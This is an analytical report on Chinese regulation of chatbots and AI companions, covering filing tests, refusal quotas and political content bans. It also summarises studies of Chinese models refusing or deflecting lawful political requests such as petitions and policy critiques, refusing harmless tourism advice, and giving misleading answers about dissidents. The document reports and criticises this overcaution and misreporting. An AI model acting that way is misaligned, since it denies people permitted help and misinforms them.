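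Article 8 lists seven kinds of prohibited activity. The first covers subversion, separatism, breaches of socialist core values, "historical nihilism", illegal religious activities and incitement of group confrontation, alongside terrorism, pornography, gambling, rumours and defamation. The next five concern self-harm and verbal abuse, the extraction of secrets or personal data, content that endangers minors, emotional dependence, and manipulation. The last covers any other illegal activities.

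Historical nihilism is the Party's term for accounts of the past that contradict its own, particularly about Mao's rule. The 2023 measures do not mention it. The new rules also encourage companion services for older people, and a woman in her seventies may well want to talk about a brother who died in the famine that followed Mao's Great Leap Forward. If the companion replies that government policy caused the famine, most historians would agree, but a regulator could call the answer historical nihilism.

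The political part grew during drafting. The December 2025 draft, which Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* translates in full, banned content that endangers national security, harms national honour or undermines ethnic unity, as well as illegal religious activities and disruptive rumours. It had separate items for obscenity and defamation. The final version merged all three items and added bans on subversion, separatism, historical nihilism and violations of core values. The draft had mentioned core values only as a standard for training data and for the wider industry, and Geopolitechs already thought that putting the training-data requirement into practice would be a major challenge.

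Meanwhile, some protections became weaker. AI Safety in China reports that the draft required a human to take over a conversation in situations such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts, while the final rules ask only for "necessary intervention measures". Singer and Sheehan had called the original requirement logistically complicated, and a stranger suddenly joining the conversation could upset the user further, so there were good reasons to soften it. The drafters lengthened the political list while making some other duties easier to meet. But they also strengthened the protection of children, so the changes don't show that the government lost interest in users' welfare.

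### Removing one part or the other

China could delete the political terms from Article 8, along with the requirement that training data fit socialist core values, and change little else in the rules. The Japanese law firm シティユーワ法律事務所 translated the complete text in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), and its articles on crisis intervention, minors, older users, personal data and usage reminders do not rely on the political terms. The safety assessment would still cover how a provider handles emergencies and complaints. Bans on pornography, incitement to crime and defamation could stay, and users would keep all the protections against suicide, dependence and manipulation.

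California's 2025 law on companion chatbots, SB 243, requires many of the same safety measures, including disclosure that the user is talking to an AI and referral to suicide prevention services, but it has no list of political offences. California relies largely on lawsuits by users, while China relies on regulators, but that difference in enforcement does not explain why China requires companion chatbots to present a correct view of history.

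If the new rules kept their political terms but dropped the protections, they would largely repeat Article 4 of the 2023 measures. Article 4 already applies to companion services because, as Latham & Watkins explain, the new rules supplement the old ones. The main additions would be the bans on historical nihilism, illegal religious activities and group confrontation. The political terms therefore add little to the legal restrictions on these services, and the protections do not depend on them.

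This overlap also means the government could already censor AI companions, which makes it less likely that it invented a child-safety rule as cover for censorship. A simpler explanation is that the drafters copied a standard list from earlier internet regulations. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 et al., 2026), written for the Chinese law firm Han Kun, mentions the general ban on illegal content only in passing and presents the rules' real "red lines" as life and health, emotional dependence, and manipulation of decisions. But copying doesn't fully explain the list, because the drafters had a shorter one in December and replaced it with a longer one.

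Deleting the political terms from Article 8 would not remove every political risk. To protect users, providers must detect extreme emotions and emergencies. They must also keep logs and assist government inspections. A system that recognises despair could probably be adapted to recognise anger at the government. The protections are useful without the political terms, but they give companies a reason to monitor very private conversations.

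### The government's reasons

The government presents these rules as responses to harm. Its official Q&A on the 2023 measures, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, cites false information, violations of personal data rights, data security and bias. It also cites instructions from Xi Jinping to encourage AI while preventing risks. For the rules on AI companions, Li Qiangzhi of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, pointed to American lawsuits accusing Character.AI of driving teenagers towards suicide. Geopolitechs summarises the three aims he named as human dignity, addiction prevention and the protection of life.

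This concern is worth taking seriously. Singer and Sheehan see the draft as a significant expansion beyond China's early focus on internet content controls. The penalties also fit the stated aims. Where other laws set no penalty, serious violations bring fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (up to about $15,000). The maximum doubles if a violation endangers life or health and causes harm. However, other laws may punish political violations more heavily, so the fines alone do not show the government's priorities.

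Xin Yanyan, a researcher at Fudan University, gives a more principled defence of combining values with safety. In an interview with Legal Affairs Reference, *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026), she argues that AI companions flatter users and draw out their secrets, and that isolated people can lose the corrections that real relationships provide. In *价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026), which compares China with the United States, she argues that American law treats AI as a neutral tool and leaves users to bear the consequences of their choices, while China recognises that users are vulnerable and builds social values into the design.

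Xin is right that a companion cannot be neutral about everything, since a designer has to decide whether it should encourage a lonely teenager to see friends or to keep chatting. But this argument supports values that serve the user, such as honesty and independence. It doesn't justify protecting the Party's account of history, and users' vulnerability could be a reason to keep political messages out of companions altogether.

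Official publicity concentrates on the protections. *China Regulates AI Human-like Interaction Services to Protect Minors* (People's Government of Hunan Province, 2026) mentions minors in its headline, and Xinhua (2026), the state news agency, described the rules as a way to curb emotional dependency. *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (Chen, 2026), in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, goes through the prohibitions in Article 8 but omits the first item, which contains the political terms. A reader who relied on these accounts would think that objecting to the rules meant objecting to child protection.

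In some countries, a court could strike down the political bans and keep the safety rules, much as France's Constitutional Council struck down only the core of the country's takedown law. According to Ge Chen, Chinese courts have no authority to apply the constitution in this way. A company that wants to offer AI companions in China therefore cannot challenge the ban on historical nihilism in court while accepting the duty to help suicidal users.

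## Approval and testing before release in China

Before offering a chatbot to the public in China, a company must register it with the CAC through a procedure called filing. Officials test the model and can keep it off the market, so filing amounts to prior approval, although the Chinese term, *bei'an*, suggests that the company only puts its service on record.

Filing applies to services that can shape public opinion or have "social mobilization capabilities", in CSET's translation of the national standard, GB/T 45654-2025. A chatbot needs approval because it might influence what people think or help them organise. The standard sets out how developers should prepare, including how many test questions they need. The example that follows is a hypothetical company in Hangzhou, in Zhejiang province, that is building a general-purpose chatbot.

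### Choosing the training data

The company must first take a random sample from each data source, such as a website, commercial supplier or published dataset, and measure how much of the sample is "illegal and unhealthy". The standard uses this phrase for material that contains any of 29 of its 31 listed risks. If the share exceeds 5%, the company may not collect from that source. It must check again after collection and leave out any source above 5%.

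Suppose the company samples 2,000 articles from a Taiwanese newspaper and finds that 120 of them, or 6%, support independence or attack the Communist Party. The company then cannot train on any of the newspaper, including its weather reports and restaurant reviews. A mainland news site with 80 such articles in 2,000, or 4%, passes, but the company must still filter those articles out before training.

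The standard also requires a "reasonable" combination of domestic and foreign data but doesn't give a ratio. CSET notes that the Chinese word for "foreign" includes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. A company that relies heavily on Chinese-language sources from those places therefore can't know in advance whether an official will accept its mix.

After filtering, the company tests the remaining data. People check at least 4,000 items of each type (text, images, audio and video), and at least 96% must be free of the listed risks. Automated tools check at least a tenth of the data, and at least 98% of that sample must pass.

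These data rules may be the easiest part to evade. In *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an explainer of the 2024 draft for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Bit Wise cites an anonymous tech worker in Beijing who argues that companies can use forbidden data and hide it from regulators. Several Chinese lawyers also told Bit Wise that the requirements to trace data and protect intellectual property are hard to enforce. Alibaba has openly asked for looser controls on training data, with more of the restrictions applied to outputs. The output tests probably matter more, because officials can question a finished chatbot much more easily than search billions of documents.

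The company might prefer to adapt an existing model. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), the technical document that came before the standard, told providers who built on another company's model to choose one that had completed filing. Some readers took this as a ban on foreign models such as Meta's Llama, while some lawyers thought enough fine-tuning would make one acceptable. The draft standard dropped the clause, according to Bit Wise.

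### The keyword library and the question banks

The company then fine-tunes its model, partly on examples that workers have labelled to make its answers safer. At least one reviewer must approve each of these examples. For testing, the company needs a keyword library and three question banks, which are fixed sets of test prompts for checking whether the model answers or refuses as it should. Appendix B of the standard gives the minimum sizes and pass marks:

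| Tool | Minimum size | What it must cover | Pass mark | Update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword library | 10,000 keywords | 200 for each of the 8 risks under core socialist values, 100 for each of the 9 discrimination risks | None | Weekly |
| General questions | 2,000 | All 31 risks: 50 questions for each of those same 17 risks, 20 for each of the others | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks | Monthly |
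| Questions to refuse | 500 | 20 for each of the 17 risks | At least 95% refused | Monthly |
| Questions to answer | 500 | 20 on each of 13 topics, including China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender and health | At most 5% refused | Monthly |

The company may test a sample of questions from each bank. For the general bank, people judge the answers to at least 1,000 randomly chosen questions, and automated tools judge the answers to at least 1,000. At least 90% of the answers must pass each check. For each of the other two banks, people check the answers to at least 300 questions.

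The keyword library and the refusal bank only have to cover socialist values and discrimination, so a company could meet both minimums without any entries on privacy or trade secrets. Bit Wise concludes that political control is the standard's main goal, though the two categories also include pornography, violence and sexism.

The refusal bank is the stricter political test. At the minimum bank sizes, the three plainly political risks, such as subversion, must account for 150 of the 2,000 general questions, or 7.5%. A model that gave forbidden answers to all of these, but to nothing else, would score about 92.5% and pass. In the refusal bank, the same risks must account for 60 of the 500 questions, or 12%. A model that answered all 60 but refused the rest would refuse only about 88% and fail. Without the refusal bank, a model with no political restrictions could pass the output tests.

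The standard also in effect requires developers to build the restrictions into the model's weights, which means every copy of the model will contain them. The 90% requirement applies to model-generated content, defined as what the model produces before any other processing, so a company can't pass by placing a filter over an unrestricted model.

All the bank sizes, pass marks and update intervals are the same as in the May 2024 draft, which CSET also translated. But the final version differs in other ways:

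- It moves the 90% requirement from an appendix into the main text.
- The question banks must cover every language that the service supports. A company can no longer test only in Chinese if its chatbot also speaks English or Uyghur.
- Companies sample each type of training data separately, where the draft asked for one sample of 4,000 items from all the data together.
- The draft required separate checks of the general answers with keywords and with classifiers. The final version combines them into one automated check.
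- It adds rules for models that run on phones and other devices.

The final version also suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again. This is a sensible way to fix known faults, but a model trained on its test questions may do worse on new ones. Neither version requires red teaming, in which the company tries to trick its model into breaking the rules.

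### A worked example

Suppose the Hangzhou company builds small question banks, with 60 general questions, 40 questions the model should refuse and 40 it should answer, and tests two versions of its model on all of them.

| Bank | Needed to pass | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, 60 questions | At least 54 clean answers | 56 (93.3%) | 58 (96.7%) |
| To refuse, 40 questions | At least 38 refusals | 39 (97.5%) | 36 (90%) |
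| To answer, 40 questions | At most 2 refusals | 1 (2.5%) | 0 (0%) |

Version A passes. Version B gives more clean answers and never refuses a question it should answer, but it fails because it answers four questions on the refusal list and the standard requires a pass on every measure.

Suppose that ten of the 40 questions to refuse fall under "undermining national unity and social stability", and that all ten ask for help with violence, such as burning down a government office. Version A refuses all ten, and few people would object. At the next monthly update, the company replaces them with ten requests for help with peaceful activity, such as writing a petition about unpaid wages or publicising a vigil for a jailed journalist. The new questions keep the same label, because officials can say that a petition or a vigil also threatens social stability.

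Version A helps with all ten peaceful requests, so it now refuses only 29 of the 40 questions, or 72.5%, and fails. To reach the 38 refusals needed to pass, the company has to train it to refuse nine of those ten requests. The retrained model can still pass the test of questions it should answer, because none of them involve petitions or vigils.

Only the ten questions have changed. The company uses the same list of risks, bank size, sampling method and pass mark, and submits the same kinds of documents. Parliament does not have to amend a law, and the score sheet does not show that the model now refuses peaceful requests. If the company instead used ten requests for help in spreading a deadly virus, under the heading of national security, the same procedure would test for a danger that most governments want to prevent.

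The example is invented. The standard does not require anyone to publish the real questions, so outsiders can't check whether such a change has happened. The standard requires developers to revise the question banks according to "actual cybersecurity requirements", and Bit Wise explains the monthly updates as a way to keep up with changing censorship directives.

### The duty to answer everything else

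The standard has a clause limiting over-refusal. A model must refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or obviously designed to produce illegal and unhealthy information, and it must answer all others. Kimi's refusal to help with a peaceful petition in Dalian seems to break this clause, since a lawful petition isn't obviously extreme.

The clause has some effect because the company must test for compliance. A chatbot that refused every question mentioning Chinese history or ethnic minorities would exceed the 5% limit on refusals and fail. The general questions don't limit refusals in this way, because a refusal contains none of the political risks and normally counts as a clean answer.

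But the company writes the questions itself, and it can choose easy ones. To cover China's political system, it can ask "How many deputies sit in the National People's Congress?" instead of "Why can't voters replace the Communist Party?" The 13 required topics account for only 260 of the 500 questions, and the company can fill the rest with subjects its model rarely refuses to discuss.

The test also counts refusals but does not measure the quality of answers. Two sentences of official history would count as an answer to a question about the Cultural Revolution. The standard does not define refusal, so a company might also count an evasive reply as an answer. A separate clause calls for accurate and helpful answers, but it measures accuracy partly by agreement with "mainstream perception", which in China depends on what people are allowed to publish.

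For specialised models, the standard can require over-refusal. The developer of a chatbot for a single field may leave topics outside that field out of the bank of questions to answer, but must then include them in the bank of questions to refuse. If the developer of a mathematics tutor leaves out Chinese history, the tutor has to refuse questions about it, including harmless ones about the Tang dynasty. A narrow product has good reason to stay on its subject, but the rule treats these questions the same as requests for subversive material.

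The clause therefore limits blanket refusals to discuss ordinary subjects more than it protects political discussion. Under the standard, a user who is needlessly refused an answer can complain only to the company.

### Submission and the regulator's tests

Once its model passes, the company applies to its local internet regulator, in this case the CAC's Zhejiang office. Bit Wise lists three documents the company must submit: the rules for labelling training examples, the list of blocked keywords and the test questions. *China’s Latest Progress on National Standards for Generative AI Security*, from SESEC, a European project that tracks Chinese standards, also lists a report on the company's assessment of its own service.

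Companies may hire an outside agency for this assessment, but industry insiders told Bit Wise that almost none do. Most companies therefore write the questions, run the test and report the score themselves. This would be a weak check if officials relied on it alone.

The standard is formally a recommendation but is close to binding for public chatbots. The "T" in "GB/T" marks a recommended national standard, and no law punishes a company just for missing its 90% mark. But the Interim Measures require services that can shape opinion to complete a security assessment and filing, and the standard describes what a satisfactory assessment contains. If the Hangzhou company ignored it, officials could treat the application as incomplete, and the company could not lawfully launch its service. SESEC writes that providers "must" assess themselves against these requirements when they file.

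Good results on the company's own test do not guarantee approval. Officials get access to the model before launch and run their own tests, which may not resemble those in the standard, according to Bit Wise. The company does not know which questions the officials will ask.

Provincial regulators often want higher scores than the standard requires, according to NetEase, a Chinese tech company that sells compliance services. It recommends at least 5,000 to 10,000 general questions instead of 2,000, and a refusal rate of at least 97% instead of 95%. In a sample of 300 forbidden questions, a model could then answer at most nine instead of 15. Bit Wise mentions no similar pressure to reduce needless refusals.

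NetEase's claim is plausible, because it works with companies that go through filing, and a regulator that runs its own tests can set a higher mark. But NetEase may exaggerate, since customers who fear a strict regulator have more reason to buy its help, and its advice predates the final standard. The claim also doesn't show how large the difference is or whether every province requires the higher mark.

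Local officials also advise applicants. In February 2026, Beijing's government said that one-on-one guidance had cut the average filing time to two months and that 216 of the city's models had completed the procedure, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). This guidance helps small companies that can't withstand months of delay. It also lets officials tell developers privately which answers they dislike, although no public record shows how often that happens.

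The number of approved services doubled in about a year, and the number of registered apps tripled. By November 2025, 611 services had completed filing and 306 apps had completed registration, a simpler local procedure for products that directly use a model already on file. By the end of that year the totals were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). By 31 October 2026 they were 1,245 and 955, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

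Foreign companies go through filing too. According to a November 2026 headline on the page of Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026), Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, completed filing for tablets and laptops.

The growth makes it hard to argue that filing has stopped the Chinese AI industry from developing. It is much weaker evidence about the effect on speech, because the notice doesn't include the number of rejected or abandoned applications or the reasons for rejection. The growth in apps also spreads the effects of each approval. If 50 apps use one approved model, a restriction in its weights affects the users of all 50, even though only one developer went through the full procedure.

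### Monitoring after launch

The Hangzhou company has to display its model's name and filing number in the app. It must also monitor what users type, using keywords, classifiers and similar tools. If a user enters forbidden material repeatedly, or often enough in one day, the company has to act, for example by suspending that user's service. The standard lets the company decide how many attempts trigger this. A historian who asks several questions about the 1989 protests could lose access just as someone who keeps asking for pornography could.

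The company also needs staff to monitor the service and keep up with national policies. If the official position on a subject changes, they can add new keywords within days, without retraining the model. The company must repeat its safety assessment after an "important" update to the model, but Bit Wise points out that the standard barely defines "important".

A model that runs entirely on a phone would be harder to control, because the user's questions don't have to reach the company's servers. The final standard therefore requires a safety module on the device that checks answers against keywords and keeps logs. When the phone connects to the internet, the module downloads new keywords. It must also be possible to upload the logs or export them from the device. Three such phone services completed filing in September and October 2026, according to the CAC.

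### The 2025 enforcement campaign

In April 2025 the CAC began a national campaign against the misuse of AI, including services launched without filing. By 20 June it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, removed over 960,000 pieces of content and taken action against about 3,700 accounts, according to *Cyberspace body handles over 3,500 violations involving AI-related products* (Jiang, 2025) in the state newspaper China Daily. MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator cracks down on AI-technology misuse in new initiative* (2025) lists faked voices, face-swapping and poor labelling of AI content among the targets.

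Shanghai's regulator looked for six types of violation in a single campaign, according to TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025). They included tools that digitally undress people, cloning of faces or voices without permission, and unregistered AI services. The first two seriously harm identifiable people, while an unregistered service may be equally harmful or may be a harmless chatbot whose developer has not finished the paperwork.

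The totals are difficult to interpret. By 12 June Shanghai alone had reported more than 820,000 removed posts, which would be most of the national figure published eight days later. Large platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Bilibili have their headquarters in the city, which could explain its high share, but the two regulators may also have counted differently. None of the figures separates political content from fraud or pornography, so they can't show how much dissent the campaign removed. They do show that regulators look for unfiled services and act against them, which gives the recommended standard more weight.

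A second campaign began in April 2026. Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) mentions disinformation and harm to minors, but also "digital swill", which covers muddled material with harmful values or distorted cultural narratives. Officials were to check whether large models were registered and how their content was reviewed. In the campaign's first phase, the CAC dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and removed over six million pieces of content, according to its July 2026 statement, republished by Xinhua. In the second phase, authorities acted against another 5.6 million posts, 49,000 accounts and 2,400 apps, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *China Cracks Down on Harmful AI-Generated Content* (2026).

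The July statement also describes how regulators deal with companies after launch. Zhejiang's office, which would oversee the Hangzhou company, examined models' review systems and training data. It told companies to improve how their systems judge meaning and to rerun tests frequently. Huawei added a filing check to its app store, which may keep an unfiled chatbot from reaching Huawei users even before an official notices it.

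### Plans for an AI law

China still had no single national law on AI as of 4 November 2026, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, had promised in July to speed up work on one, according to TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* (2026). On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official at the agency, repeated the promise and announced safety standards and ethical guidelines for the whole life cycle of AI systems.

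National Business Daily's *如何应对人工智能就业替代风险？* (2026) reports Wang's statement that the government plans to review its AI rules regularly, change those that no longer fit and give companies time to adapt. It will also support "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies can try out products under supervision with more room for mistakes. Wang also promised clear and predictable requirements, which would help developers who now have to guess what score a provincial office wants.

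Most of the harms Wang named have little to do with dissent: job losses, algorithmic discrimination, deepfakes, privacy leaks and emotional dependence on AI. But GB/T 45654-2025 already covers chatbots from data collection to monitoring after launch, and a new law could make the standard's thresholds and the political items on its list of risks legally binding. The law could also let companies challenge a refused filing before an independent body. In the newspaper's account, Wang mentioned neither possibility.

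## Why developers refuse more than a rule requires

China's published rules do not mention petitions, but Kimi refused to help with a lawful one in Dalian. Developers can have good business reasons to restrict more than the law requires. Legal scholars call this collateral censorship, and they observed it in internet companies long before chatbots existed.

### Collateral censorship

*Free Speech Is a Triangle* (Balkin, 2018) describes collateral censorship, in which a state targets one party to control the speech of another. The state orders a company to block certain speakers and threatens to punish the company if it fails. Balkin credits the legal scholar Michael Meyerson with coining the term in 1995 and cites Germany's NetzDG as an example of such regulation.

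Suppose the owner of an online message board is liable for defamatory posts, and a user writes that a company is hiding its losses. The owner may have to pay damages if the claim is false, and gains almost nothing if it is true, even though investors would benefit. Because the owner can't easily check the company's accounts, deleting the post is the safe choice. Wu (2011), in *Collateral Censorship and the Limits of Intermediary Immunity*, points out that true whistleblowing is among the most useful speech and can also be the riskiest for a website to carry.

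Any penalty for speech makes some people hold back. Wu argues that the particular harm of collateral censorship is that the same penalty makes a website suppress more than the author would have. The author may want to build a reputation, take revenge or warn other people. The website gets none of these benefits, and its advertising income hardly depends on any single post. The author also knows the facts, while the website has to judge a huge number of posts quickly.

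A newspaper is different because it chooses and edits its articles. As Balkin notes, the law assumes that a publisher has an interest in defending what it prints.

A chatbot's developer could be compared to either the newspaper or the message board. Its own model writes the answers, which makes it look like a speaker. Wu also excludes cases where the law creates a liability specifically for the intermediary, and China's filing duties apply only to providers. But Wu's test for a speaker depends on incentives, and by that test the developer is closer to the message board. The user wants the petition, but the developer earns only a tiny part of a subscription fee from writing it, and few customers will leave over one refusal. The theory is therefore a good guide to how developers will behave, even if it's a weaker argument for giving them legal immunity.

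### When refusing is the cheaper choice

A simple model shows how the incentive works. A developer has to decide whether its chatbot should answer a request, and four quantities matter:

- **p** is the chance that the answer breaks the rule.
- **V** is the value of answering, such as a satisfied customer.
- **F** is the penalty for an answer that breaks the rule.
- **c** is the cost of a wrongful refusal, meaning the refusal of a request that the rule allows.

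If the chatbot answers, the developer gains V and faces an expected penalty of pF, so the expected result is V − pF. If it refuses, the developer pays c only when the answer would have been lawful, which has a chance of 1 − p. The expected result is then −(1 − p)c. Refusing is better when −(1 − p)c is greater than V − pF, which simplifies to:

p > (V + c) / (F + c)

The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody has measured these quantities for a real developer.

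| Value of answering (V) | Penalty (F) | Cost of a wrongful refusal (c) | The developer refuses when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 17.5% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 20 | 2.1% |
| 10 | 100 | 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 100 | 98 | 50% |

When a wrongful refusal costs nothing, the developer in the top row refuses a request even if the answer is 98% likely to be lawful. A cost of 20 raises the threshold for refusal to a 17.5% chance that the answer is unlawful, but a tenfold increase in the penalty lowers it back to about 2%. For the developer to answer whenever the answer is more likely lawful than not, a wrongful refusal has to cost almost as much as a breach.

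Vague rules make over-refusal worse. Suppose 1,000 users ask about a strike and officials would object to 50 of the answers. A developer that can identify those 50 requests refuses only them. If it can't tell them apart, each answer has a 5% chance of breaking the rule, as far as it knows. If it refuses whenever that chance is above 1%, it refuses all 1,000 requests, including 950 that the rule allows. Raising the threshold to 17.5% would make it answer all of them, including the 50 that officials would object to.

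Penalizing wrongful refusals therefore lets more forbidden answers through. If the 50 answers would help someone spread a deadly virus, most people would accept 950 needless refusals to block them. A severe penalty for allowing forbidden answers makes sense when the harm is that serious, but it's much harder to justify when an answer would embarrass a minister.

In China, a company could lose permission to operate over a forbidden answer. Regulators do little to discourage wrongful refusals beyond limiting them in a test whose questions the company writes itself. The model therefore predicts that Chinese developers will refuse many lawful political requests.

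The model simplifies by assuming that developers calculate a probability for each request. In practice, they choose training examples and filter settings that affect whole subjects at once, so their systems can also refuse requests that carry no risk. V and c also vary between companies. A company that sells to foreign customers may lose more business by refusing than one that serves only the Chinese market.

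### What Chinese models withhold

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, four from China and five from the United States, in 2023 and 2025. The questions were requests for information, not for help with a protest. A typical one was "Please tell me about the reporter Gao Yu." They drew the subjects from Human Rights Watch reports, events that China had censored on social media, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. For most of the models, they asked each question in 100 separate conversations.

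The supplement to Pan and Xu gives figures for questions in Chinese. The ranges come from different settings for how much a model's answers vary.

| Model | Origin | Refused to answer | Completely inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | China | 60% | 8% |
| DeepSeek | China | 36% | 21–23% |
| Ernie Bot | China | 32% | 18% |
| ChatGLM | China | 10% | 9% |
| Llama 2, uncensored version | US | 3% | Not measured |
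| GPT-4 | US | 2% | 10–11% |
| Llama 2 | US | 1% | Not measured |
| GPT-4o | US | 0% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 | US | 0% | 6–7% |

The two groups differ clearly in their refusal rates but not in their inaccuracy rates. GPT-4 gave more completely wrong answers than BaiChuan or ChatGLM, and only DeepSeek and Ernie Bot stand out for inaccuracy.

Some of the wrong answers look like more than ordinary errors. One Chinese model, asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, replied that no official information in China identified him as a democracy activist, and reminded the user to obey the law. Another, asked about internet censorship, didn't mention the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites, and said that the government manages the internet lawfully. Other answers invented facts, including one that called Liu Xiaobo a Japanese scientist.

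Pan and Xu tested whether gaps in Chinese-language training data could explain the refusals. If so, the models should refuse more often in Chinese than in English. They did, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. This weakens the explanation without ruling it out. A model uses the same weights in both languages, so one trained mostly on censored Chinese documents may lack the information in English too. The count of refusals also includes short replies such as "I do not know", which may reflect a real lack of information.

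Pan and Xu also checked whether Chinese models were worse or more cautious in general by looking separately at 30 less sensitive questions, on subjects such as Xi Jinping, the 1911 Revolution and George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The refusal rates of Chinese and American models were much closer on these questions. Across the full set, Chinese models refused most often about democratic movements and least often about Chinese leaders and policies.

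This is good evidence against general weakness, but it is less informative about training data. Pan and Xu chose the 30 subjects using their own judgment and then confirmed that information about them was available on Baidu, a censored Chinese search engine. A Chinese developer can therefore easily find training documents on these subjects.

The timing is consistent with an effect of regulation. The version of ChatGLM in the study, released before the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023, refused 10% of the questions, while the three later Chinese models each refused at least 32%. But ChatGLM is only one model, and its academic origins could also explain the difference. Pan and Xu stress that their study is observational and doesn't establish that regulation caused the refusals.

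When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, it declined, which is hard to justify under any reading of the rules. They suggest that the reason may have been nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao, in which case a restriction on politics had extended to tourism.

### The same request in different places

All 145 questions concern China, so they can't test whether a Chinese model would refuse the same request about another country. To find out, Liu and colleagues gave ten models 216 political requests, including the pair of petitions about campaign finance.

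The test requests cover 18 policy disputes, such as pension reform or rules on protest zones. For each dispute, the user asks either for help organising other people or for help expressing an opinion alone, usually in an essay. The organising requests involve protests, petitions, boycotts, sit-ins, strikes or public meetings, and all of them specify peaceful and lawful activity. The two kinds of request differ in collective-action potential, the degree to which a request helps people organise together rather than only express an opinion. The user either supports or opposes the policy, and the request concerns China, a foreign democracy or an invented place.

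The four Chinese models refused 86.1% of the requests about China and 24.0% of the matching requests about a foreign country. For invented places the rate was 28.5%, so unfamiliar place names do not explain the gap. The results for individual models, in English, vary considerably:

| Models | Refused, about China | Refused, about a foreign country | Change when the request involves organising |
|---|---|---|---|
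| Doubao | 98.6% | 61.1% | +49 points |
| DeepSeek | 90.3% | 11.1% | −2 points |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 70.8% | 12.5% | +42 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 84.7% | 11.1% | +19 points |
| All four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | +27 points |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | +14.5 points |
| Two small open-weight models | 36.8% | 22.2% | +43 points |

Every Chinese model refused far more often when the request was about China. Doubao also refused most requests about foreign countries, which raises the group's average. The other three refused about 12% of those requests.

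Across all three settings, the Chinese models also refused organising requests more often (59.7%) than opinion requests (32.6%). Earlier research on Chinese social media found a similar pattern, in which censors tolerated a good deal of criticism but removed posts that could lead people to act together. The models refused even requests that supported the government, including 23.6% of requests to write in favour of a policy and 53.7% of requests to organise in favour of it.

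DeepSeek was an exception to this average. It refused organising and opinion requests about equally often, which looks more like a general block on Chinese politics than a rule against organising.

Organising can also make a model cautious when politics isn't involved. Liu and colleagues included 12 requests about activities such as a charity book drive, and organising raised the refusal rate for these by only 8 points. The increase was much larger for political requests, which suggests that politics matters. But with only four Chinese models, their strictest test could not rule out that the difference was due to chance.

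### Refusing criticism that organises nobody

The Chinese models refused 42% of the requests that asked them to criticise a policy but not to organise anyone. This average includes requests about foreign and invented governments, so the rate for criticism of the Chinese government is almost certainly higher. A citizen who writes an essay against a pension reform, using official statistics and answering the opposing arguments, is clearly not inciting subversion.

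Liu and colleagues checked whether the models simply confused criticism with organising. They gave the Chinese models the same requests, in Chinese, but asked them only to classify each one. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi correctly identified criticism as non-organising 95.2% of the time. Doubao declined to classify most of the organising requests about China, so its results are harder to use.

The three models also refused about a fifth of the requests that they had labelled as non-organising. DeepSeek refused 35% and Kimi 8%. This comparison combines classifications in Chinese with refusals in English, so the exact figures may change in a test that uses one language. But the models' refusals can't be mainly due to a failure to distinguish organising requests from non-organising ones.

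Refusing to help with so much criticism may not even suit the government. Liu and colleagues explain that authoritarian rulers have reasons to tolerate some complaints, because these reveal corrupt officials and failing policies. A social media censor can leave a complaint online and read it, but if a chatbot refuses to help write the complaint, it may never reach anyone.

### The comparison that found no clear difference

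These results do not mean that Chinese models refuse political requests more than American ones in every test. In a separate comparison, Liu and colleagues matched 58 harmful political requests with 58 other harmful requests of similar severity. The political ones were for help with things like rigging elections, censoring the press or planning a military coup.

The American models refused 64.7% of the political requests and 94.3% of the other requests. The Chinese models refused 88.8% and 100%. The gap between the two groups was 18.4 points larger for political requests. To see whether chance could produce this result, the researchers divided the eight models into two groups of four in all 70 possible ways. About 24% of the divisions gave a difference at least as large. The 18.4-point difference disappeared when they left out GPT-4o and Gemini.

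Not every refusal in this comparison is censorship. A model should decline to help rig an election, and on this test the Chinese models were stricter than Gemini, which refused only 20.7% of the political requests. An overall refusal rate is therefore a poor measure of censorship. The matched requests are more informative because a petition is equally harmless in Lyon and Guangzhou.

### Deflection in Chinese

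When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the effect of organising stayed about the same, but the gap between China and foreign countries shrank from 62 points to 18. This was partly because the models more often gave evasive or heavily qualified help, such as sending the user to official channels or surrounding a little advice with warnings. Such answers made up 23% of the political replies in Chinese and 2% in English. When the researchers counted them as failures to help, the gap rose to 32 points.

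Deflection of this kind is harder to measure than an open refusal. The wider count may exaggerate the restriction, because many of the answers in the 23% did provide part of what the user wanted. The narrower count leaves out deflections entirely, such as when a user asks how to organise a petition and receives two paragraphs about the local complaints office instead.

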